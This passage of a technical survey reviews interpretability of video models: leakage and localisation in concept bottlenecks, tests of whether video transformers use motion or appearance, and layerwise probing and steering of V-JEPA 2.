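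Editing can also expose leakage, because replacing the predicted concept scores with the true concepts removes any other information the scores carried. Parisini and colleagues compared two bottlenecks with nearly identical concept and task scores on synthetic pictures of 3D shapes. Given the true concepts, one performed as well as a classifier trained on true concepts, while the other scored 67 points lower. They warn that a good result on this test is weaker evidence than a bad one, because some leaky models also respond well to edits.

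*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having because real concept lists are rarely complete. With only 22 concepts for identifying bird species, a bottleneck without leakage was 47.6 percent accurate. A model with 500 extra unnamed units alongside the concepts reached 73.3 percent and predicted the concepts about as well. It also responded well to edits when trained with a penalty for predicting the wrong label from the true concepts. Of the five units with the largest weights for each class, it shared an average of 4.3 with the bottleneck without leakage, compared with 4.5 between two training runs of that bottleneck.

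So the leaky model appears to use its concepts sensibly. Still, about 26 points of its accuracy depend on unnamed units. When only the leaky model identifies a bird, its list of concepts probably leaves out what made the difference. Rudin makes much the same complaint about post-hoc explanations.

Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the input, so restricting concepts this way may not solve the problem. MoTIF's video classifier receives up to about 2,000 continuous scores, which could capture even more. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested image bottlenecks that, like MoTIF, get their concept scores from vision-language models, and found that many predicted the right label from poor concepts.

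*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a control that shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. Accuracy should drop to chance if the model relies on what its concepts mean. One bottleneck that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly. MoTIF has no concept labels to shuffle, but replacing its vocabulary with random words would be a similar test. If its accuracy on SSv2 barely fell, the concept names would explain very little about its predictions.

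### Concepts that respond to the wrong place

A score can also be correct for the wrong reason. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, hid either the part of the picture that a concept refers to or an unrelated part, and measured the average change in the concept's score:

| Pictures | Relevant part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
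| Synthetic triangles and squares | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

For birds, it hardly mattered which part was masked. The model could predict the colour of a masked tail because tails tend to match heads and bodies. The synthetic shapes were independent of one another, so the network couldn't infer one from the others, and masking suggests that it used the right shape. But Raman and colleagues could push the same network's concept scores from one extreme to the other by searching for the most damaging change outside that shape.

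Heat maps suggest the same problem, but with less certainty. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, but they suspected that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to bottlenecks. Alshami and colleagues tested six models and found that 26 to 40 percent of a concept's heat fell on the correct part of the bird with Grad-CAM, compared with 53 to 68 percent with a variant called Guided Grad-CAM. Checking a built-in explanation with heat maps is therefore subject to the errors of post-hoc methods.

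Testing the models on altered images avoids that difficulty. In synthetic bird images with one attribute replaced by another, the models detected the new attribute only 28 to 34 percent of the time, which is below chance. Alshami and colleagues think this suggests that the models memorise the usual combination of concepts for each species.

All these experiments use still images, tables or digits. The closest test on video, described in the last section, evaluated DANCE on videos with altered backgrounds, but it examined motion concepts rather than where in the frame a score comes from. In video, a score could also come from the wrong moment. A test for that would hide the frames in which a person throws a ball and check whether the score for "throw" stays high.

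### One clip explained both ways

In an invented example, two models label a six-frame clip of a person sitting down as "sitting down", each with a confidence of 0.90. One is an opaque transformer, explained by a Shapley value for each frame. The other is a concept bottleneck model that scores "standing" and "sitting" in every frame.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
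| What happens | Standing | Knees bend | Halfway down | Touches the seat | Seated | Seated |
| Post-hoc frame score | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| "Standing" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Sitting" | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The frame scores show which frames raised the confidence from 0.10 for an empty clip to 0.90. Frames 1 and 5 contributed most, but as with the three-frame door clip, the scores don't show whether the model compared the two frames.

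The concept timeline shows the order in which the concepts appeared, with "standing" falling as "sitting" rises. It doesn't show that the label depended on that order. A classifier that averages over the frames would receive 0.37 for "standing" and 0.50 for "sitting" whether the clip ran forwards or backwards.

To find out whether order mattered, the experimenter has to run either model again. The transformer test requires shuffling the frames, which creates a clip unlike any in the training data, while the bottleneck test can shuffle the columns of the timeline and leave every frame untouched. This is an advantage of the bottleneck, although shuffling the columns can't detect order that the encoder has already used within a window.

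Now suppose the camera tilts down as the person sits, so that the chair gradually comes into view, and suppose "sitting" responds to the chair alone. The timeline could be exactly the one above. Some checks would reveal the fault and others wouldn't:

| Check | If "sitting" responds to posture | If it responds to the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Set the score to zero | The label changes | The label changes |
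| Shuffle the timeline | Shows whether the classifier uses order | The same result |
| Blur the person in frame 5 | Score drops to about 0.1 | Score stays near 0.9 |
| Film an empty chair | Score near 0 | Score near 0.9 |
| Film someone sitting down on the floor | Score rises | Score stays near 0 |

The first two checks fail because they start from the scores. Blurring works better, but a seated person covers much of the chair, so it is hard to blur one without the other. The new clips give the clearest answer and contain nothing artificial. A heat map traced back from the "sitting" score should also highlight the chair. If it does, a post-hoc method would have caught a mistake in a built-in explanation. MoTIF made the opposite mistake in the lipstick clip, where "barber chair" responded to a seated person.

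### When each is the better choice

For a decision with serious consequences, a bottleneck is the better choice if it is about as accurate as the opaque alternative, its concepts cover what the decision depends on, and someone has checked its scores with clips like the empty chair. In recipe recognition, the concept model of Yoshiyama and colleagues lost only about a point of accuracy. A bottleneck also suits settings where an expert will correct the concepts during use, if filling in the concepts' true values improves the predictions.

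Post-hoc methods are the better choice when the goal is to understand how an existing model works, or when nobody can list the concepts in advance. Rudin accepts opaque models for discovering patterns in data, and studying how V-JEPA 2 represents movement is that kind of discovery.

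## Do video transformers rely on motion or on appearance?

People can guess "diving" from a photograph of a swimming pool, and a network trained on videos can learn the same shortcut. To measure how much a model depends on time, researchers remove one kind of information from every clip in a dataset and record how far accuracy falls. Each way of doing this has a side effect:

| Test | What stays | What goes | Side effect |
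|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | The appearance of one moment | Order, movement and all other frames | The frame may be blurred or uninformative |
| Shuffled frames | The appearance of every frame | Order and smooth movement | False jumps between frames |
| Reversed frames | Every frame and its neighbours | The direction of time | Some events become physically odd |
| Animated noise | Movement | Appearance in single frames | A texture unlike any training clip |

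### Actions that people cannot recognise once shuffled

A model may do worse on a single frame than on the whole video because it needs the order of the frames, or because that frame doesn't show a necessary detail, such as a hand on a door handle. Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019), in *Only Time Can Tell*, therefore preferred to shuffle the frames, which removes their order but keeps every frame. To find which actions require order, they tested people instead of networks, since a network might fail simply because it is bad at using time.

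People tend to see movement between successive pictures even when the order is random. To prevent this, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues showed the frames alternately in the left and right half of the screen, with the other half black. Viewers chose among 5 to 15 similar classes, so the wrong answers for a cooking clip were other cooking classes. A class counted as temporal if viewers recognised it more than 70 percent of the time with the frames in order and their accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points when the frames were shuffled. For Something-Something, the predecessor of SSv2, the required drop was 60 points. The researchers also added classes that viewers often confused with the temporal ones.

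Only 32 of the 400 Kinetics classes and 18 of the 174 Something-Something classes qualified as temporal. Ski jumping had the largest drop, 73 points, because stills of other kinds of skiing look much the same. Many Something-Something classes were still recognizable after shuffling, although the dataset's designers had tried to make objects uninformative. The selection has some noise, since one class, lifting one end of something and letting it drop, appears in both the 50 temporal classes and the 50 static ones chosen for comparison.

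Sevilla-Lara and colleagues scored convolutional networks by their accuracy on the temporal classes minus their accuracy on the static ones. I3D had the best overall accuracy, 51.5 percent, but a difference of only 3.6 points. R3D was one point less accurate overall, but its difference was larger, at 5.2 points. They suspect that I3D favours static classes because its training starts from filters learned on still images.

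### The best single frame

A random frame understates what one frame can reveal. Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, replaced it with a learned choice, which they call the atemporal probe. The frozen image-text model CLIP encodes a handful of frames separately. A small transformer receives these vectors and the question, without any position codes, and selects one vector:

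$$\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}\mapsto x_i .$$

The probe passes this vector on unchanged and picks the answer whose text vector is most similar to it. Training on correct answers can teach it only which frame to choose. If the frames show a blank wall, a blurred hand and an open door, it can learn to choose the door. The accuracies in percent were:

| Benchmark | CLIP, one frame | Atemporal probe | Video model |
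|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT-MC | 84.8 | 93.2 | 92.1 (VideoCLIP) |
| How2QA | 50.1 | 65.1 | 60.9 (HERO+) |
| NExT-QA | 43.7 | 49.2 | 49.7 (HGA) |

The probe beat strong video models on two benchmarks and nearly matched a strong video model on NExT-QA, a benchmark intended to focus on questions about causes and time. Even counting questions could often be answered from a single frame that showed enough of the items.

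Buch and colleagues also used an ensemble of probes to select the NExT-QA questions that probably can't be answered from a single frame. On this subset, the probe scored 20.2 percent, about the same as guessing, and HGA scored 44.1 percent. The probe scored low partly because the questions were chosen to be hard for probes like it. Still, the gap was 24 points on this subset and only half a point on the whole benchmark, so the easy questions had hidden most of HGA's advantage.

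The probe compares all the sampled frames before choosing one, so it uses slightly more information than a single frame contains, but it never uses the frames' order. Its score is best read as describing the benchmark. If the probe reaches 93 percent, a video model could reach the same score without using time, but it may still use it.

Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, reached a similar conclusion by training a model on single frames. The model combined several frames only at test time, yet it outperformed existing methods trained on multiple frames. Lei et al. attributed this to a "static appearance bias" in popular datasets.

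### Benchmarks that give the answer away

The same weakness turned up in newer benchmarks for video language models. Cores and colleagues ran the model Tarsier-34B on NExT-QA with less and less of the video:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full video | 79.0% |
| Shuffled frames | 78.5% |
| Reversed frames | 77.6% |
| One random frame | 71.3% |
| Question and answers only | 47.6% |
| Guessing | 20.0% |

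Frame order added at most 1.4 points here, while the text alone was enough to score almost 28 points above guessing. MVBench, a set of 20 tasks meant to require information about time, had similar problems. On four of its tasks, GPT-4o averaged 62.8 percent with one random frame, 65.8 percent with the video and 67.5 percent with the video's frames shuffled.

Some of the text shortcuts arose because language models had written the incorrect answer options. One option was the impossible action "remove something into something". In the counting task, "3" was correct for 90 of the 200 questions. Without the video, GPT-4o answered "3" 88 times and scored 44.0 percent, close to the best video model's 46.5 percent. Open-ended questions did not solve the problem, because a language model has to grade the answers and the score can depend on which model does so. On one such dataset, a text-only Llama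 3 scored 29.1 percent when GPT-3.5 graded it and 51.9 percent when Llama 3 did.

Cores and colleagues built TVBench to close these gaps. Its questions come from fixed templates, so the wording gives few clues to the answer. Since the wrong answers differ from the right one only in order or timing, knowing which television show a clip comes from doesn't help either. With text alone or a single frame, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored no better than chance. The fall of Tarsier's score to near chance on shuffled TVBench videos is therefore evidence that the model uses frame order. Shuffling made little difference to its score on NExT-QA, but that result reveals little about the model.

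The November 2026 update of TVBench covers 35 models. With step-by-step reasoning, even Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reaches 79.09 percent, 8 points behind the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. Current models can evidently work out the order of events in short videos most of the time. The text-only and single-frame tests are worth repeating with these models, since a stronger model may find shortcuts that GPT-4o missed.

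### Movement without appearance

The opposite test removes appearance and keeps the movement. *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (Ilic, Pock and Wildes, 2022) introduced the Appearance Free Dataset, made from UCF101 videos. Each clip starts with a frame of random coloured pixels, which then move according to the optical flow estimated between successive frames of the real video. Fresh noise fills the areas that a moving body uncovers. Any single frame looks like television static, but viewers can see a person doing push-ups as soon as the clip plays.

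To check whether the noise frames still revealed appearance, they trained an image network on single frames. It recognised 65.6 percent of the original frames but only 1.1 percent of the noise frames, about the rate of guessing among 101 classes. It recognised 29.4 percent of optical flow images, which still reveal some appearance because they show the outline of whatever moves.

For a comparison with people, Ilic and colleagues chose five classes that look alike in stills: swings, lunges, push-ups, pull-ups and jumping jacks. Both the ten participants and the networks practised on noise clips before the test. Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, repeated the experiment with 22 people and newer networks, but without any noise clips in training. The accuracies in percent, where guessing gives 20, were:

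| Viewer | Trained on noise? | Normal clips | Noise clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2022 | Yes | 98.9 | 89.8 |
| MViT | Yes | 95.1 | 22.2 |
| X3D-M, a convolutional network | Yes | 98.8 | 71.5 |
| E2S-X3D, with optical flow | Yes | 99.4 | 90.8 |
| People, 2026 | No | 98.9 | 84.0 |
| TimeSformer | No | 93.9 | 24.0 |
| MViTv2 | No | 100.0 | 26.8 |
| DINOv3, averaged frames | No | 80.7 | 24.1 |
| X3D-M | No | 95.5 | 24.9 |
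| CG2-X3D, with optical flow | No | 94.8 | 68.4 |

The transformers' low scores don't show that these models can't use motion. MViT reached 39.8 percent on the full 101-class noise dataset, far above the 1 percent expected from guessing. Its five-class version started from that trained network, so a failed fine-tuning run explains its score of 22.2 percent better than an inability to use motion does.

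The X3D-M rows show that the network can learn to recognise actions from movement alone, but that ordinary videos don't teach it to do so in a way that carries over to noise. The same architecture scored 71.5 percent after training on noise and 24.9 percent without it. The two studies trained it somewhat differently, though hardly enough to explain a gap of 47 points. TimeSformer's 24.0 percent supports only the conclusion about ordinary videos, because no one has yet reported a comparable test of TimeSformer after training on noise. The networks with optical flow have an easier task, because a noise clip has roughly the same flow as its original, so one part of the network receives nearly familiar input.

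Results from DINOv3 suggest why video transformers come to rely on appearance. Kumar and Giese averaged its vectors for separate frames, which discards order and movement, and still got 80.7 percent accuracy on normal clips from five classes chosen because they look alike. A network fine-tuned on such clips therefore needs little motion information. Neither study includes VideoMAE or V-JEPA 2, which learn from video without labels and might transfer better.

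### Measuring static and dynamic units

In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly each unit (one channel of a layer) responds to static and to dynamic information, which accuracy tests don't show. They made two kinds of clip pairs. In a static pair, both clips have the same frames, but in one clip they are shuffled. In a dynamic pair, both clips have the same movement, but an algorithm has repainted them in different artistic styles, changing their colours and textures.

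Let $z_1^F(i)$ and $z_2^F(i)$ be the activations of unit $i$, averaged over the clip, for the two members of a pair of type $F$. The measure is their correlation across all pairs:

$$s_F^i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(z_1^F(i),z_2^F(i)\bigr)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(z_1^F(i)\bigr)\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(z_2^F(i)\bigr)}} .$$

The correlation serves as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one activation reduces uncertainty about the other. If the two are jointly Gaussian with correlation $\rho$, their mutual information is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, so a stronger correlation means higher mutual information.

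Suppose a unit has activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four clips. For the shuffled copies it has 1, 2, 4 and 3, and for the repainted copies 2, 4, 1 and 3. The correlations are 0.8 and 0, so the unit follows what the frames show and loses track when the colours change. With a threshold of 0.5, a layer of four units might look like this:

| Unit | Correlation in static pairs | Correlation in dynamic pairs | Type |
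|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | Static |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Dynamic |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Joint |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Neither ("residual") |

A second formula summarises the layer. With $S_F$ as the average correlation for pairs of type $F$, and a value of 1 for pairs of identical clips, the share of type $F$ is

$$\frac{e^{S_F}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}}+e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}}+e^{1}} .$$

The average correlations are 0.55 for static and 0.40 for dynamic, which gives shares of 29 percent static and 25 percent dynamic. These shares are calculated from the correlations, not by counting units. A layer with a perfect static correlation and no dynamic correlation would still get a dynamic share of 15.5 percent.

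Kowal and colleagues applied the measure to TimeSformer and MViT, both trained on Kinetics-400. In both models, the static share was larger than the dynamic share throughout. The dynamic share rose until about the middle of the network, then levelled off and fell slightly. In the final layer, nearly all units were static or joint. Among the networks they tested, only those that process many frames at a high rate, such as the fast branch of the convolutional network SlowFast, had a substantial number of purely dynamic units.

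The joint units are hard to interpret. Kowal, Siam and colleagues acknowledge in their extended study, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), that shape confounds the two factors. Repainting a door changes its colour but not its outline, so a unit that recognises the outline in single frames would correlate in both kinds of pairs and count as joint without responding to movement. The opposite error is also possible, because a unit that measures how much the picture changes from frame to frame may rank clips the same way after shuffling, and would then count as static or joint.

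The measure also casts doubt on a dataset. Diving48 contains 48 kinds of dive that differ by a single rotation or flip, and its creators designed it to require motion. These are the shares, in percent, for two convolutional networks, SlowOnly and FastOnly:

| Training data | SlowOnly, static | SlowOnly, dynamic | FastOnly, static | FastOnly, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 38.4 | 21.4 | 30.9 | 27.3 |
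| Diving48 | 34.0 | 23.1 | 27.3 | 23.8 |
| SSv2, first study | 30.7 | 28.2 | 21.9 | 31.6 |
| SSv2, extended study | 32.6 | 23.6 | 23.0 | 28.5 |

By this measure, Diving48 produces about as much dynamic information as Kinetics. Kowal and colleagues recommend SSv2 instead, but SSv2's lead over Diving48 with SlowOnly shrank from 5.1 points to 0.5 in the extended study.

Their other experiment gives better evidence. They trained and tested new networks on shuffled clips. On Diving48 and Kinetics, these networks kept most of the accuracy of normally trained ones, but on SSv2 they lost much more. The drop in accuracy on SSv2 must come from the missing order and movement, because the networks had already been trained on shuffled clips.

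### What a change in accuracy can prove

Training on shuffled frames tests whether a dataset can be learned without frame order, while shuffling at test time tests whether a trained model relies on order for a particular task. Neither test can prove that a model contains no temporal information, even if shuffling has no effect. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues trained the same architecture once on temporal classes and once on static ones, and shuffling harmed the first network far more. A model may therefore be insensitive to shuffling because its training task didn't require order, even if its architecture can use it.

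Researchers can also shuffle frames during pretraining, as Sun and colleagues (2023) did with VideoMAE. If the pretrained network still does well, frame order was not necessary for learning useful features. However, a VideoMAE pretrained on ordinary clips could still have learned about order, and fine-tuning on ordered clips could teach either network about it.

Kowal and colleagues' measure likewise describes what a network contains, which can differ from what its accuracy requires. In their extended study, they periodically switched off the most static units during training on SSv2. The share of dynamic units in the last layer rose from 10.7 to 80.0 percent, but accuracy barely changed, from 54.2 to 54.0 percent. A milder version gave the best accuracy, 55.2 percent. Because this training suppresses exactly the units that correlate in static pairs, some of the rise in dynamic units may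 reflect the measure more than any new sensitivity to movement. Removing units from a trained SlowFast network gave firmer evidence that the unit types matter. On SSv2, removing 70 percent of the dynamic units lowered performance by 5 percent more than removing the static ones did. The study reports no such test for TimeSformer or MViT.

A good score on SSv2, the dataset where order matters most, doesn't prove that an encoder represents movement either. Carreira and colleagues reported in 2024 that an image encoder can score respectably on it. The classifier may need only the order of the stills, as with DINOv2's features for opening and closing, so shuffling them would also lower the score of an image encoder paired with a classifier.

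When shuffling frames lowers accuracy, the cause may be that the clip looks unnatural, as with the blurred and frozen clips in removal tests. Reversing a clip is less disruptive because most neighbouring frames still fit together. For some actions, reversal also changes the correct label, for example from "opening a door" to "closing a door". A model that predicts the new label has responded to the reversed order. If reversal had only disrupted the model's predictions, the errors should be spread across all the wrong labels.

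### Order in the video language models of 2026

Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, used this kind of scoring on seven open models from three families. These models receive the order of a clip in up to three ways: through the frames, written timestamps, and the position codes of the video tokens. Ordinary reversal puts the frames in reverse order but still assigns the position codes from first to last, so the model receives a consistent backwards film. Rahman also created a conflict by reversing the frames but keeping each frame's original position code.

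In one clip, the background turns from pink to blue. The conflict version reverses the frames, so they run from blue to pink, but the codes still mark the pink frames as early. Qwen3-VL answered "from blue to pink", and across the questions it gave the reversed answer 2.4 times as often as chance. Molmo2 answered "from pink to blue". It described the reversed event correctly when the same frames came with matching codes, so the codes alone had changed its answer.

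Single-frame tests cannot detect this difference, because both families score about 20 points higher with the full video than with one frame. Shuffling the frames lowers both scores by about 15 points. Yet if a program gave the models frames in the wrong order with the right codes, Molmo2 would probably still work but Qwen3-VL would not.

Even consistent backwards films are a biased test. In six of the seven models, 59 to 75 percent of the errors on these films matched the correct answer for the forward version, compared with about 37 percent expected if the errors were random. The models tend to answer as if events run in their usual direction, and this accounts for part of the accuracy lost when films are reversed.

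On the benchmark TempCompass, Rahman separated what several frames add from what their order adds. The figures are percentage points, with Molmo2 before the slash and Qwen3-VL after it:

| Question about | Full video minus one frame | Full video minus shuffled frames |
|---|---|---|
| A changing attribute, such as colour | 46 / 52 | 37 / 37 |
| Order of events | 29 / 21 | 33 / 30 |
| Direction | 17 / 19 | 14 / 12 |
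| Speed | 11 / 11 | 5 / 1 |
| Kind of action | 9 / 5 | 1 / 1 |

Frame order matters most for questions about changing attributes and sequences of events, which a model can answer by comparing still frames. It matters less for questions about direction, which are more likely to be about movement. It hardly matters for questions about naming an action, and the models get about half of those right when the frames are blank.

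The speed questions reveal the most about motion. If the models judged speed by how far objects move between neighbouring frames, shuffling the frames would make those movements larger and spoil many answers. Shuffling lowered Molmo2's score by only 5 points and Qwen3-VL's by 1, so they probably judge speed in some other way, for instance by how much the frames differ overall.

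## Where inside the network does motion become readable?

Layerwise probing can show at what depth in the network motion becomes readable. Shuffling or reversing a clip can't show this, because it tests the whole network at once. In layerwise probing, the experimenter freezes a trained encoder and trains a separate probe on each layer's activations. If the probe on layer 3 can't distinguish leftward from rightward movement but the probe on layer 9 can, the layers in between have put that information into a form the probe can read.

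### What the probe receives

Joseph and colleagues did this for V-JEPA 2 in three sizes and for VideoMAE-v2. The Large version of V-JEPA 2 has 24 layers and turns a 16-frame clip into 1,568 tokens of 1,024 numbers each. Most of their probes apply a linear map to $\bar h$, the average of a layer's tokens:

$$f(\bar h)=W\bar h+b .$$

The output is one number for speed and two for direction, the sine and cosine of the angle. Direction takes two because a single number would put 359° and 1° far apart, although they are nearly the same direction. A sine of 0.87 and a cosine of 0.5, for example, mean 60°.

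If only 16 of the 1,568 tokens carry a ball's direction, averaging all the tokens shrinks their signal to about a hundredth, and the signals from two balls rolling in opposite directions may cancel. Linear probes on individual patches avoid this, as do attentive probes, which receive all the tokens and learn how much weight to give each one. However, an attentive probe can also calculate a direction that the encoder never did, for instance by comparing the ball's position in early and late tokens. A linear probe on the average is much less able to do this, although it too may rely on positions instead of motion.

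For physical plausibility, Joseph and colleagues used the matched possible and impossible videos of IntPhys. For motion, they rendered 392 short clips of one ball rolling across a floor, seen from above. The clips cover eight directions and seven speeds, with seven starting points for each combination. Another 280 clips show the ball accelerating from rest.

### A jump a third of the way through

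In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, linear probes trained to distinguish possible from impossible clips had accuracy near chance (50 percent) in the early layers. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy rose steeply to between 85 and 95 percent. Joseph and colleagues call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. The same jump appeared for vanishing objects, changing shapes and broken trajectories. The largest VideoMAE-v2 had a similar transition, but the smaller versions had no reliable one.

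| What the probe predicts | Where it becomes readable |
|---|---|
| Speed, size of the acceleration | From the earliest layers |
| Direction of motion | About a third of the way through |
| Possible or impossible event | About a third of the way through |
| Ordered or shuffled frames | Similar to possible or impossible |
| Number of objects, ImageNet class, SSv2 action | No jump at that depth |

The last row matters because deeper layers tend to be better at many things, so we could learn nothing about time from a jump shared by every task. SSv2 actions lack the jump, which fits the earlier evidence that a classifier can recognise many of them from a few stills.

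Speed is readable much earlier than direction, plausibly because a fast ball changes more pixels between frames than a slow one, and averaging preserves the total amount of change. Direction depends on how the change is arranged. Probes on single patches support this explanation. In the early layers, signals about direction are tied to particular places in the picture. Between layers 7 and 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, direction becomes readable from individual patches all over the frame. From then on, a probe trained on one half of the picture also starts to work on the other half, so the network has begun to represent "moving right" in the same way wherever the ball is.

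Direction emerged at the same depth in CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos with several colliding objects, but the probe fit far less well. Its $R^2$, the share of variance explained, reached only about 0.2 when averaged by object shape, compared with 0.97 for the single ball in V-JEPA 2 Large.

Plausibility is easiest to read in the middle third of the network. It becomes harder to read towards the output, as does physical information generally, so probing only the final layer would underestimate the encoder. Joseph and colleagues checked this with a task closer to V-JEPA's own training. They trained a new predictor to predict the next representation and used its error as a measure of surprise. The middle layers again gave the best results, but layer 0 also did surprisingly well, presumably because the predictor could learn to compute what the encoder hadn't yet computed.

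### Do direction and plausibility share a code?

A ball that reverses in mid-air is impossible because its direction changes for no reason, so a network might judge plausibility with the help of its code for direction. To test this, Joseph and colleagues compared the subspace spanned by the direction probes with the one spanned by the plausibility probes. With orthonormal bases $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, the principal angles $\theta_i$ between two subspaces follow from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $Q_A^\top Q_B$:

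$$\cos\theta_i=\sigma_i .$$

An angle of 0° means a shared direction and 90° means none. From the emergence zone to near the output, the mean angle between motion direction and plausibility was 69° to 75°, and the mean angle between speed and plausibility was 80° to 83°.

Neither the direction subspace nor the speed subspace overlaps with the plausibility subspace more than a random subspace of the same size would. Direction looks closer to plausibility than speed does only because its subspace is larger. A random subspace of $k$ dimensions captures on average a share $k/1024$ of any other. At layer 8, the direction subspace has 136 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance is 13.3 percent, or an angle of about 69°. The measured values are 12.9 percent and 69.1°. The speed subspace has 28 dimensions, so the angle expected by chance is about 80.5°, and the measured angle is 80.7°.

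The angles can't establish Joseph and colleagues' conclusion that the network does not reuse direction of motion to judge plausibility. Let $d_1$ be +1 if the ball moves right in the first half of a clip and −1 if it moves left, let $d_2$ be the same for the second half, and call the clip possible if $d_1d_2=1$. If all four combinations are equally common, the product is uncorrelated with either $d_1$ or $d_2$, even though it is computed only from them. A network that computed plausibility this way could represent it at right angles to direction of motion while still depending completely on that direction.

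Their experiment on attention is better evidence. Around the emergence zone, some attention heads begin to attend mainly to nearby tokens, while others keep looking far away. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention to nearby tokens in these layers only and rescaled the remaining weights. A distance of one time step is one tubelet, or two frames:

| Blocked links | Direction ($R^2$) | IntPhys (%) | ImageNet (%) |
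|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Up to 3 patches away | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Up to 1 time step away | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Both sets: 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

The last row is the most striking. Blocking either set of links alone barely affects direction, so each seems able to substitute for the other. With both blocked, the probe can hardly read direction at all, though the encoder still recognises still images almost as well as before. "Local" is a loose description of some of the other rows. With eight time steps, blocking everything up to three steps away removes 69 percent of all links, including those within a token's own time step. Blocking the same number of links at random would show how much of the damage is due to their being local.

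Joseph and colleagues read the table as showing that direction and plausibility share the same mechanism. The table also shows that a block can damage one much more than the other. Blocking three time steps reduces plausibility to chance while direction is still at 0.83. The combined block, in the last row, destroys direction, yet plausibility stays at 61.7 percent, about the same as when seven patches were blocked and direction was nearly intact. If the plausibility probe relied on the same direction code, its score should have fallen much further under the combined block. These results support their claim of separate codes more strongly than the angles do.

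### A ring, and many more dimensions

At the end of the emergence zone, many units in the feed-forward layers respond selectively to direction. Joseph and colleagues fitted each unit's activation $y$ as a function of the angle $\theta$:

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_{\cos}\cos\theta+\beta_{\sin}\sin\theta .$$

A unit with $\beta_{\cos}=3$ and $\beta_{\sin}=4$ responds most strongly to movement at 53°, and its response swings by 5 above and below its mean. At layer 8, the preferred directions of such units cover the full 360° and form a ring when plotted. The ring alone is weak evidence of direction tuning, because the formula assigns a preferred direction to any unit, even one that carries no information about direction. The stronger evidence is that the curve fits well and the ring is orderly at layer 8, whereas the tuning is sporadic at layer 0. Neurons in the motion-processing part of the primate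 brain have a similar arrangement.

Changing the activations in the plane of this ring did not reliably change the direction that a probe read, so the code must have more dimensions than two. To count them, Joseph and colleagues used iterative orthogonalisation. They train a probe, remove from the activations everything that lies along its axes, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until the probes fail. If the rows of $X$ are the clips' activations and the columns of $Q_k$ are the axes of probe $k$, each removal is

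$$X^{(k+1)}=X^{(k)}-X^{(k)}Q_kQ_k^{\top} .$$

For example, if an activation is (3, 4, 2) and a probe has the single axis (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation's component along that axis is 5. Subtracting 5 times the axis leaves (0, 0, 2), so the next probe can only find information in the third number.

In the emergence zone, they estimate about 20 independent features for plausibility and 40 to 50 for direction, with the direction estimate rising to as many as 80 near the output. The accuracy of successive direction probes followed a sawtooth pattern, which they take as a sign of paired sine and cosine features. Speed probes showed no such pattern.

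These counts are probably too high. Each probe has 1,024 inputs and fewer than 400 clips to learn from, so it finds its axis only approximately, and removing that axis leaves some of the signal behind. Suppose rightward clips sit at (1, 0) and leftward clips at (−1, 0), so that direction of motion occupies exactly one dimension, and the first probe finds the axis (0.8, 0.6). Removing it leaves the clips at (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.36, 0.48). A second probe can still separate the two groups perfectly, so the method counts two dimensions. The totals also depend on when one stops adding probes. At layer 8, the subspace has 136 dimensions in the overlap analysis, while the 25 probes in the steering experiment give only 50 dimensions.

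### Steering direction

The steering experiment puts the probes to use. Joseph and colleagues split an activation $x$ into the part inside the direction subspace, with basis $V$, and the rest, $x_\perp$. They then replace the inside part with coordinates $c^*$ chosen so that all the probes report a target angle:

$$x^*=Vc^*+x_\perp .$$

Using one probe's axes left the decoded direction more than 80° from the target, hardly better than doing nothing. Using all the probes' axes at layer 8 brought the error below 0.5°. But a tiny error on these probes would be close to guaranteed, because the method solves for exactly the values that make them output the target.

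A stricter version in the appendix uses steering probes trained on 240 clips and measures the result with a new probe trained on 103 others. With 20 steering probes, the error fell from 82.9° to 11.9°, but with one to five it stayed above 50°. So the intervention changes something that an independent probe also detects, though steering along a few axes is not enough. This test still measures only a probe's output. Passing the altered activations to V-JEPA 2's own predictor and checking whether it predicts a different position for the ball would show whether the model uses this code.

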